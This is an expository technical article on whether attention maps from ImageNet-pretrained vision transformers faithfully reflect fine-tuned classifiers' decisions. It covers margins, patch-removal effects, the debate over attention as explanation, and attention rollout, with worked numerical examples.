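# Whether ImageNet pretraining aligns a transformer's attention with the decision boundary of the fine-tuned classifier

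## Vision transformers, ImageNet pretraining and fine-tuning

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and passing information between them. Researchers have trained such networks to sort good parts from defective ones and to recognise disease in scans and photographs. Along with the predicted class, the inspector or clinician often gets a heatmap that is bright over some regions of the image. A bright region over a scratch does not prove that the classifier called the part defective because of the scratch, although that is the natural reading. The classifier could have relied on the lighting at the edge of the frame instead.

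Some papers assume that attention maps, which are heatmaps made from a transformer's attention weights, faithfully explain the model's decisions. *Optimizing deep learning models for glaucoma screening with vision transformers* presents them as more reliable than older kinds of heatmap because they derive from a mechanism inside the model. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, accepts that the maps are intuitive but treats their faithfulness as an open question. Few studies test it. *StoneXAI-Net*, a paper on kidney stones in CT images, repeats an earlier review's warning that heatmaps often appear without any quantitative check, and Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found the same problem in papers on industrial inspection.

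Most of these classifiers began as transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and were then fine-tuned on a smaller task. In an audit of product-defect images, Jia and colleagues concluded that attention inherited from ImageNet pretraining appeared only partially aligned with the fine-tuned classifier's decision boundary, the border in the space of images where the predicted class changes. Attention trained from scratch on a different dataset, of semiconductor wafer maps, appeared better aligned.

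### From patches to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the plain vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer, a network designed for sequences of words, to sequences of image patches. Cutting an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into squares $P$ pixels wide yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The wafer maps in the audit are 64 by 64 pixels, with patches 4 pixels wide, so each map yields 256 patches.

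A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of fixed length $D$, called a token. The network then adds a class token to the front of the sequence, which starts as the same learned vector for every image. Each token also receives a position embedding, a learned vector that marks its place in the sequence. Without it, the later layers would have no record of where in the image a patch came from.

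The tokens pass through a stack of identical layers, and self-attention is the part of each layer where they exchange information. From every token the layer computes three vectors, by multiplying the token with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. The layer turns these products into weights and uses the weights to average the values:

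$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax exponentiates each number in a row and divides the result by the row's total, so each row of $A$ contains positive weights that sum to one. Row $i$ gives the weight of each token's value in the update to token $i$. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the products would grow with $d$ and push nearly all the weight in a row onto a single token.

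The class token's row is the one that matters for heatmaps. In the wafer example, it has 257 entries, one for the class token itself and 256 for the patches. Arranging the 256 patch entries in their original 16 by 16 grid gives the simplest kind of attention map.

There are many such rows to choose from, because each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and the layer joins the heads' outputs and mixes them with another learned matrix. The small network that Jia and colleagues trained on wafer maps has 12 layers of 3 heads, with $D = 192$, so each head works with vectors of length 64. One image therefore produces 36 attention matrices, each 257 by 257. To show a single heatmap, a researcher has to choose a way to reduce these matrices to 256 numbers.

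After attention comes the feed-forward part, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Both parts have a residual connection: the layer adds the result to what was there before instead of overwriting it. If $z_\ell$ stands for all the tokens after layer $\ell$, then

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell,$$

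where MSA is the multi-head attention just described, MLP the feed-forward network, and LN a normalisation that rescales each token. Because of the added $z_{\ell-1}$, a token keeps its earlier content even where its attention goes entirely to other tokens.

The classification head takes only the final state of the class token as input. In a fine-tuned model, the head is normally a single linear layer, a matrix $W$ that converts this vector into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The patches can therefore affect the prediction only through the class token, and they can affect the class token only through attention. This is the best reason to expect attention to reveal what the classifier used. One reason for doubt is that $W$, which determines what counts as evidence for which class, does not appear in the expression for $A$.

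Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined attention maps for example images and judged that the model attends to regions relevant for classification. They also measured how far across the image each head gathers information. Some heads in the lowest layers already spanned most of the image while others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. The network has to learn these patterns because the architecture does not impose them.

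### ImageNet and pretraining

Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, slide small filters across the image, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A plain transformer has almost no such assumption and must learn spatial relations from data, which takes many images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on about 1.3 million images without strong regularisation were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. The transformers matched or outperformed those networks only after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

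ImageNet supplied much of that data. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Each category corresponds to a concept in WordNet, a lexical database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Researchers more often use a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images, which the organisers made for a yearly competition. The subset's photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one human-checked label. Wafer maps and ultrasound scans don't resemble the images in these classes, which cover animals, plants, foods, tools and environments such as lakesides (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024).

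Pretraining means training on such a large dataset before adapting the network to the task of interest. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict human labels. In self-supervised pretraining, it learns from the images alone, through tasks such as filling in masked patches or recognising that two altered copies show the same picture (a contrastive objective). Dosovitskiy and colleagues briefly tried predicting masked patches. After fine-tuning, ViT-Base, the smallest of their three model sizes, reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch and 4 points worse than supervised pretraining. Supervised pretraining shapes attention around whatever separates the labelled classes, such as one dog breed from another, while self-supervised pretraining has no classes to separate.

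"Pretrained on ImageNet" is therefore a loose description. For example, the 728 fine-tuned transformers in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) share one architecture and descend from five pretrained networks. Three of the five are public models: one trained on the 1,000-class subset, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset and then the subset. Of the other two, one was trained with a supervised objective and one with a contrastive objective. The same paper notes that people rarely train vision transformers from scratch, and that most published models come from a few widely shared starting points.

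The training recipe also varies. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced DeiT, which keeps the ViT architecture but changes the training so that ImageNet's 1,000-class subset is enough. One variant adds distillation, in which the transformer also learns from the outputs of another trained network, called the teacher. A convolutional teacher worked better than a transformer teacher of comparable performance. Jia and colleagues used DeiT-Tiny, a small model in this family, as the pretrained plain transformer in their product-defect test.

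The case for pretrained weights is strongest when task data are scarce. In *IViT*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the same transformer on 19,000 images of six skin diseases, once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones. Accuracy settled at about 94% with pretraining and about 66% without. The pretrained network was more accurate at every learning rate they tried, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the gap. On a two-class product-defect task with 3,748 training images, Jia and colleagues got 87% balanced accuracy from the pretrained transformer and 55% from one trained from scratch, where guessing would give 50%.

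Convolutional networks also benefit from pretraining, though less so. In *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025), the larger pretrained networks reached their best scores with roughly half of the fine-tuning images, while the same networks trained from scratch needed all of them to approach those scores.

These gaps make attention harder to study, because on a small dataset a pretrained transformer and one trained from scratch differ in accuracy as well as in where their attention came from. An attention map from a network with 55% accuracy may faithfully represent a decision that is barely better than chance.

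### Fine-tuning, freezing and training from scratch

To fine-tune a vision transformer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the head that scores the pretraining classes with a linear layer that has one output per new class and all its weights set to zero. Everything below the head is the backbone. If the new images are larger than the pretraining images, the patch grid also grows. With 16-pixel patches, going from 224 to 384 pixels per side raises the number of patches from 196 to 576. The pretrained position embeddings then no longer fit the grid, so researchers usually interpolate them.

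In full fine-tuning, training updates every weight in the network, including the matrices that produce queries and keys. Attention can therefore change. It does not change at once, if the head starts at zero. The error signal reaches the backbone only after multiplication by $W$, so at the first step it vanishes and only the head moves. From the second step on the backbone moves as well, starting from attention patterns that already worked for ImageNet. How far they travel is an empirical matter. If a new head and some changes to the value vectors are enough to solve the task, there is little pressure on the attention weights to move. (The term is not quite standard. In *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes* (2025), "full" fine-tuning means starting from a self-supervised backbone instead of from a network that already works as a classifier.)

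When the backbone is frozen, training updates only the head. This takes little compute and is a common way to test how much information a pretrained representation already contains. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fitted a regularised least-squares regression from the frozen vectors to the class labels, which has an exact solution.

Suppose two teams train different heads on the same frozen backbone, one to detect scratches and the other to detect stains. For any photograph, a map made only from the backbone's attention weights will be identical for both classifiers, even when one labels the photograph "defective" and the other labels it "fine". The map may happen to highlight the region that one classifier uses, but it cannot be specific to either decision because the attention weights don't depend on the head.

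Full fine-tuning lies between this case and training from scratch, and mixtures are common. Li and colleagues, for example, first froze the backbone and then fine-tuned the network.

A transformer trained from scratch starts with random weights. These are usually small, so the products of queries and keys are close to zero and the softmax spreads each token's attention almost evenly, at about 1/257 per token in the wafer example. Any pattern that emerges later must come from the task's own images and labels. It is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed, that from-scratch attention fits the task better. With or without pretraining, the training loss depends on attention only through its effect on the class scores.

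### Swin, a transformer without a class token

Some vision transformers have no class-token map. The most important of these for the audit is Swin, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Swin Transformer* to process large images with less computation. Swin computes attention only inside local windows, by default 7 by 7 patches, and shifts the grid of windows in every second layer so that information can cross their borders. Between stages it merges each 2 by 2 block of neighbouring patches into one, so the feature map of a 224-pixel image shrinks from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7, much as it does in a convolutional network. The head classifies the image from the average of that last map, which Liu and colleagues found to be as accurate as using a class token.

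Swin has no class token, so it has no row of attention weights from the classifier's input back to the patches. Attention rollout, a popular method that multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, is therefore undefined on Swin, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) note in their benchmark of explanation methods, *Does Explainability Transfer?*. Heatmaps for Swin usually come from Grad-CAM, which weights the features in the last map by the gradient of one class's score. These heatmaps can look like ViT attention maps, but they don't show attention weights.

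## What it means for attention to match a decision boundary

A decision boundary is a set of images and an attention map is a set of weights for one image, so the two cannot literally match. Jia and colleagues use "aligned" informally, inferring alignment from how the probability of the predicted class falls as pixels are removed. A more precise test needs a measure of where each image lies relative to the boundary and a way to attribute that measure to patches of the image.

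### The margin and the effect of a patch

Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that the classifier gives class $k$ on image $x$, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and let $c$ be the predicted class. The margin is the lead of the predicted class over its closest rival:

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} f_k(x).$$

The margin is zero on the boundary. If $c$ stays fixed while a researcher alters the image, the margin turns negative as soon as another class scores higher. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses nearly the same quantity to measure interventions on an image classifier, but with the true class in place of the predicted one. The two versions agree on every correctly classified image. When the classifier is wrong, the true-class margin is negative even before the image is altered, which makes it awkward for explaining the classifier's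 decision.

Now remove patch $i$ and call the result $x_{-i}$. The effect of the patch is the change in margin:

$$\Delta_i = m(x) - m(x_{-i}).$$

If removing the patch that contains the scratch lowers the margin from 4 to 1, that patch has an effect of 3. A patch with a negative effect moves the prediction toward a rival class.

Attention is aligned with the decision to the degree that it ranks the patches in the same order as their effect on the decision. Kendall's $\tau$ is a common measure of this agreement. It takes the number of pairs of patches that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, which is 32,640 for a wafer map with 256 patches. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

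This definition leaves open whether to rank patches by $\Delta_i$ or by its absolute value, and which fill to use. Attention weights are never negative, so a patch that counts against the predicted class can reasonably receive a high weight. Ranking by absolute value counts high attention on such a patch as a match, while ranking by $\Delta_i$ does not. The signed ranking fits better when an inspector sees the map as evidence for the prediction. The value of $\Delta_i$ also depends on the fill, because a black square and a blurred square are different inputs.

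Redundancy is a harder problem. Suppose a part has two scratches, each in its own patch, and either is enough for the classifier to label the part "defective". Removing either patch alone barely changes the margin, so both appear unimportant. Deletion and insertion scores reduce this problem by progressively removing or restoring many patches.

One could also use the boundary's geometry directly. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) builds heatmaps from the normal vectors of nearby boundaries to identify which features place an input on its side of the boundary. A normal vector is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points along the shortest way across. Where the boundary is smooth, the gradient of the margin at a boundary point is such a vector, so the two approaches are related for very small changes to the pixels. Removing a whole patch is a large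 change, but it is closer to what people mean when they ask whether the scratch mattered.

### Why probability is a weak substitute

Most tests of heatmaps track the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, the softmax makes this probability a function of the margin alone:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

Suppose changing one patch lowers the margin from 10 to 5, and changing a second lowers it from 5 to 0. The first change moves the image halfway to the boundary but lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993, while the second lowers it to 0.5. A score based on the change in probability would therefore give the first patch almost no importance, even though both changes lowered the margin equally.

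Other researchers have met the same problem. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, calculates that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in the output score, although the probability changes by less than one percentage point. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) used log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper limit, to choose between several crops of an image because their probabilities were all so close to 100%.

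In a two-class model, saturation doesn't change the ranking of patches within a single image, because a larger fall in margin always means a larger fall in probability. It causes problems when someone averages the falls over images or compares two networks. Suppose that removing the top-ranked patch halves the margin in both networks, from 10 to 5 in the first and from 2 to 1 in the second. The probability falls by 0.007 in the first and by 0.15 in the second. The first network's map looks much less faithful, even though its top patch accounted for the same share of the margin. A pretrained network and one trained from scratch can easily differ in confidence this way.

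When only probabilities are available, log-odds are a good substitute for the margin. With two classes, they equal the margin. With $K$ classes, they compare the predicted class with all the other classes combined instead of only the strongest one, so they fall below the margin by at most $\log(K-1)$, which is about 2.1 for the nine wafer classes.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments on language models, gives another reason to prefer differences between scores. A transformer's layers add their outputs to a running sum, and a score difference is a mostly linear function of that sum, so researchers can attribute parts of the difference to individual components. They can't divide a probability this way, because the same contribution can change it a lot or hardly at all, depending on the probability's starting value.

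The margin's units are arbitrary, since doubling every class score doubles every margin without moving the boundary. Comparisons between networks should therefore use rankings, or express each effect as a fraction of the image's original margin.

### One backbone, two boundaries

Write $z(x)$ for the final state of the class token. A linear head computes $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot z(x) + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the row of weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ a constant. Classes $c$ and $k$ tie where

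$$(w_c - w_k)\cdot z(x) + b_c - b_k = 0.$$

This is a flat surface in the space of class-token states, and the head alone determines its position and tilt.

The scratch detector and the stain detector from the earlier example share a frozen backbone, so they have the same attention map for a photograph that shows both defects. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Patch | Attention | Effect on the scratch detector's margin | Effect on the stain detector's margin |
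|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Stain | 0.3 | 1 | 6 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

For the scratch detector, attention puts all three pairs of patches in the right order, so $\tau = 1$. For the stain detector, it gets only one pair right, so $\tau = -1/3$. A better formula for combining attention heads and layers would not help, because it would still give both detectors the same result. Attention alone therefore cannot encode a boundary, and how well it agrees with one depends on the classifier head.

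Full fine-tuning lets attention adapt to the task, so the scratch team and the stain team would end up with different backbones and different attention maps. But after training, anyone could still replace the head of the fine-tuned network, which would move the boundary without changing the maps. Fine-tuning makes alignment more likely, but the degree of alignment has to be measured.

The same limit applies within a single network when an image contains more than one candidate class, because an attention-only map is identical whichever class the user asks about. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of each image one at a time, once with the top-ranked patches first and once with them last, and scored each map by the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27 and the best class-specific map scored 0.38. On two-class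 images from VOC, a set of photographs labelled with every object class present, rollout scored only 0.15 and the best class-specific map scored 0.46. Rollout's lack of class information is a natural explanation for the wider gap, though the methods also differ in other ways.

### Same features, different heads

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, tested how much the head affects a heatmap. They froze a range of pretrained backbones, trained linear heads on them to classify ImageNet, and compared the heatmaps from two training losses. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, depends only on the differences between class scores, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

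To score the maps, they built grids of images from different classes. For each class in a grid, they measured what share of the map's positive weight fell on the image of that class. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes a class score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. MoCov2, BYOL and DINO are self-supervised pretraining methods.

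| Pretraining | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, binary cross-entropy | Localisation, cross-entropy | Localisation, binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |
| Supervised | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |

With CLIP, a backbone trained to match images with text, localisation rose from 19% to 51%. Within each row of the table, the features are the same and accuracy hardly changed. Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the classification layer is trained affects explanations more than the choice of pretraining does.

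Their explanation starts from the fact that adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to every class's weights shifts all scores on an image by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities and cross-entropy loss do not change. The LRP map for a single class score does change. They constructed two heads that differ only by such a shift and so make identical predictions on every image. LRP maps scored 65.7% on the grid test for one head and 11.9% for the other.

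These two heads have very different maps but the same boundary, whereas in the frozen-backbone example two boundaries shared one map. The margin is unaffected because $\Delta w$ cancels in $w_c - w_k$, and a heatmap of the difference between two class scores would avoid the problem for the same reason. Binary cross-entropy removes the ambiguity during training because it penalises high scores for the wrong classes.

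For vision transformers, the effect depended on how much the explanation method uses the head. With a supervised ViT-B/16, binary cross-entropy improved a class-specific transformer method by 15.7 points and attention rollout by 0.4. Rollout gained 3.3 and 4.8 points with two self-supervised backbones. Even these small gains are puzzling, because a map made only from attention weights cannot depend on the head. If every image in the grid is scored, the map's average score is fixed at one divided by the number of images. The gains must come from another part of the procedure, perhaps gradients in the implementation or a selection of test images that depends on the head.

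The improvement is also mostly in localisation. Gairola and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the least important pixels first and measuring how stable the prediction stayed. With conventional backbones, the heads trained with binary cross-entropy did consistently better only for LRP, and results for the other methods were mixed.

### Localisation, plausibility and usefulness

Localisation compares a map with a region that a person marked. It measures alignment only if the classifier relies on that region, which is usually in doubt. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much localisation and alignment can differ. They trained a DenseNet, a convolutional network, to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays, then fine-tuned it in two ways. In one version, an extra loss pulled its Grad-CAM maps into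 the regions that radiologists had marked, and in the other it pushed them out.

| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Maps pulled in | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Maps pushed out | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Maps pulled in | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Maps pushed out | 0.87 | 0.00 |

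AUC measures how well the network separates X-rays that show the condition from those that don't. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's brightest point falls inside the marked region. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, two equally accurate networks have hit rates of 0.93 and 0.00.

Baniecki and colleagues take this as a warning that such benchmarks evaluate the network and the explanation method together. The hit rates don't show whether the extra loss trained the network to use different parts of the X-ray or moved the maps while the network kept using the same evidence. Removing the marked region and measuring the change in margin would help to distinguish these possibilities. DenseNets have no attention maps, but the same problem applies to attention maps because a human outline contains no information about the classifier. In the product-defect test, the pretrained ViT's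 maps overlapped the marked defects more than any other network's but had the worst deletion score.

A map is plausible if it convinces a person. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. If a network detects defects from the lighting at the edge of the frame, the faithful map is bright at the edge and looks wrong to an inspector. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that faithfulness alone is not enough and aims for transformer maps that are also plausible to people. That is a reasonable goal for a display, but a map tuned to look right is harder to use as evidence that the network is right.

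Attention can also improve accuracy by gathering context from patches whose removal would barely change the classification, so attention weights need not rank patches by their effect on the output. A classifier can work well even with nearly uniform attention, because the value vectors already contain the information needed for classification. In attention transfer, a new network uses the attention patterns of a pretrained one. Higher accuracy would show that these patterns are useful for learning, but not which patches determine the class.

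### The dispute over attention as explanation

NLP researchers argued about most of this before vision transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers that read a text with a BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network, and then combined the words into one vector with a single attention layer.

They first compared attention with other measures of importance, including leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. Leave-one-out is like the patch effect defined above, but it uses the absolute change in probability instead of the change in margin. The average Kendall $\tau$ between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.3 on film reviews, 0.38 on medical records of patients with diabetes, 0.44 on those of patients without, and between 0.05 and 0.14 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Agreement with gradients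 was similarly modest.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Using an optimiser, they could often find very different weights that kept the output within 0.01 of the original. A heatmap of these weights would highlight different words for the same prediction. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

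Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the evidence from altered weights. The optimiser set the attention weights freely and separately for each text, whereas a trained component produces them in the real network. An average film review has 179 words, so many different sets of weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

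They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They retrained the classifiers with attention fixed to be uniform. On news articles the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was contributing almost nothing there. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight networks from different random starts to see how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, which makes the altered weights less remarkable.
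- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the attention weights to a simpler network that looks at each word alone. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the weights of the trained classifier, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole network to copy the original's outputs while attending elsewhere. This worked, but its attention could not stray as far as the separately optimised weights without changing the outputs. On film reviews its weights lowered the simpler network's score to 0.700.

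The borrowed-weights test is good evidence that trained attention picks out informative words. It is weaker evidence that attention is faithful, because it measures how useful the weights are to a second network, not what the first network relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

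Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) came closest to testing the boundary. They removed items in order of importance and observed how soon the decision flipped, which happens when the margin reaches zero. Attention predicted importance only noisily, and rankings that also used gradients often did better. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites two other researchers who asked why the faithfulness of attention matters when other methods already measure importance directly. For image classifiers, it matters in practice because people already present attention maps as evidence.

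The argument over altered weights matters less under the margin-based definition, which requires only that attention's ranking agree with the effects, not that attention be the only possible explanation. The weak correlations are more serious, and an experiment by Jain and Wallace suggests a possible cause. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In the recurrent network, each word's vector also contains information about its neighbours, so attention to that position is not attention to that word alone.

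A vision transformer mixes its tokens in every layer. By the last of twelve layers, the token at the scratch's position may hold information from the whole image, and other tokens may hold information about the scratch. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found strong mixing in language transformers, although tokens also kept much of their original identity. This is a reason to expect imperfect alignment in image models. The BiLSTM experiments don't show how large the problem is, because a BiLSTM with one attention layer is a very different network.

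The one exception was records of patients with diabetes, where a few words revealed the diagnosis and changing the attention to them changed the output. A small defect on an otherwise clean part may be a similar case.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that if an attention head has more tokens than entries in each value vector, different weights can give exactly the same output, so the weights are not identifiable. This result is particularly relevant to image models such as the wafer network, which has 257 tokens and value vectors of length 64. Each output is a weighted sum of 257 vectors in a 64-dimensional space, so one could shift the weights in at least 192 independent directions while keeping their sum at one and the output unchanged.

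A real network cannot produce all of those shifts. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the weights are computed from queries and keys, so the size of the key vectors restricts which patterns can occur. With the keys fixed and 64 entries in each query, a row of attention can vary in at most 64 dimensions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) still treats the problem as real for long inputs. It describes a fix by Brunner and colleagues that removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, but what remains is no longer a set of positive weights that sum to one. It then proposes a different projection that keeps this property. Heatmaps of raw attention include the part that doesn't affect the output, so some of the brightness of a patch may come from that part.

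## How to extract an attention map, and what each method leaves out

The method a researcher uses to reduce a network's many attention matrices to one heatmap partly determines how much the mixing of tokens matters. The simplest methods use only the attention weights. Others also use the classification head, so their maps change with the class being explained.

### Final-layer attention

The quickest method takes the class token's row in the last layer $L$ and averages it over the $H$ heads:

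$$a_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h^{(L)}[\mathrm{cls}, j],$$

where $j$ runs over the patches. The researcher drops the class token's attention to itself and arranges the rest in the patch grid. This takes one forward pass, the same one that produces the prediction. The map depends on neither the class nor the head.

The last layer is a natural choice for an attention map because it produces the vector that the classification head uses. By that layer, though, each token also holds information from other positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the consequences in a six-layer text transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the words one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the class token's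 attention was 0.69 in the first layer, close to zero in layers 2 to 4, and 0.29 in the last layer.

*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that attention in the final layers of image models shifts towards the background. A heatmap of the last layer alone can therefore miss the object even if earlier layers attended to it.

### Attention rollout

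Abnar and Zuidema's solution was to trace attention back through every layer. Attention rollout averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, adds an identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}.$$

The map is the class token's row of $R$, again without its first entry. Like final-layer attention, rollout takes one forward pass and does not use the target class or the classification head.

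A network with two layers, a class token and two patches is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the attention rows in layer 1 are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the class token, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for patch 1 and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for patch 2. In layer 2, the class token's row is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Halving these numbers and adding one half on the diagonal gives

$$\hat A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^{(2)}[\mathrm{cls}] = (0.6,\ 0.1,\ 0.3).$$

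Multiplying the row by the matrix gives the rollout scores:

$$\text{patch 1: } 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.29,$$
$$\text{patch 2: } 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.31.$$

The remaining 0.40 belongs to the class token. Each product is the weight of one path through the network, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, and rollout adds up the weights of all the paths. The largest term for patch 1, 0.18, comes from information that passed from the patch to the class token in layer 1 and stayed there. Final-layer attention omits this path and gives patch 2 three times the weight of patch 1, while rollout gives the two patches almost equal weight.

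The finished heatmap can hide that near-tie. As is common, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) takes the map from a ViT with a 14 by 14 patch grid, enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolation, and then rescales it so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the two-patch example, rescaling turns 0.29 into 0 and 0.31 into 1, so one patch looks black and the other white even though their original values differ by only 0.02.

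In the verb experiment, last-layer attention had a correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out words, and rollout had one of 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.54 for the small verb model. This gap resembles the contrast between pretrained and from-scratch attention in images, but the two models also differ in size and task, so pretraining may not be the cause.

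Their paper also introduced attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input to the class token. In the last layer, it correlated with the effects about as well as rollout did. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is a serious obstacle for images with hundreds of patches.

### Why rollout fails on Swin

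Swin has no class token, and its attention matrices from different stages cannot be multiplied together. Each matrix covers only one window, and for a 224-pixel image the number of tokens falls from 3,136 in the first stage to 49 in the last.

To apply rollout to Swin, a researcher could assemble the windows into one large matrix per layer, give each of four merged patches a quarter of the weight, and average the rows at the end. The result would depend on several assumptions that are not part of the standard formula. Of the seven transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested, only the plain ViT had the class-token attention that rollout needs.

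### What attention weights leave out

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) emphasises that patches exchange information only through attention. Rollout traces these connections but does not measure the information that passes through them. According to *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), it leaves out value projections, output projections, normalisation and feed-forward layers.

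The value vectors matter most directly, because the layer multiplies each patch's value vector by its attention weight and adds the result to the class token. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a patch with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 adds one of length 0.2. The second patch therefore has more than three times the influence on the class token, despite receiving a third of the attention.

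Attention weights also leave out the direction of the vector that a patch adds. If that vector points towards the weights of a rival class, the patch lowers the margin even though its attention weight is positive. Feed-forward layers can then amplify or erase what a token received, and the attention matrices do not show this.

Rollout also assumes that every residual connection carries exactly half of the information. A small error in this assumption can reverse the ranking of the patches. In the two-patch example, if the residual share in layer 2 were 60% and attention's share 40%, the class token's row would become (0.68, 0.08, 0.24), and the rollout scores would be 0.29 for patch 1 and 0.27 for patch 2.

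The assumption that the residual connection carries half the weight in each layer becomes implausible over many layers. After 12 layers, the path that uses only residual connections has a weight of $1/2^{12}$, or 1 in 4,096, although in practice tokens keep much of their original identity.

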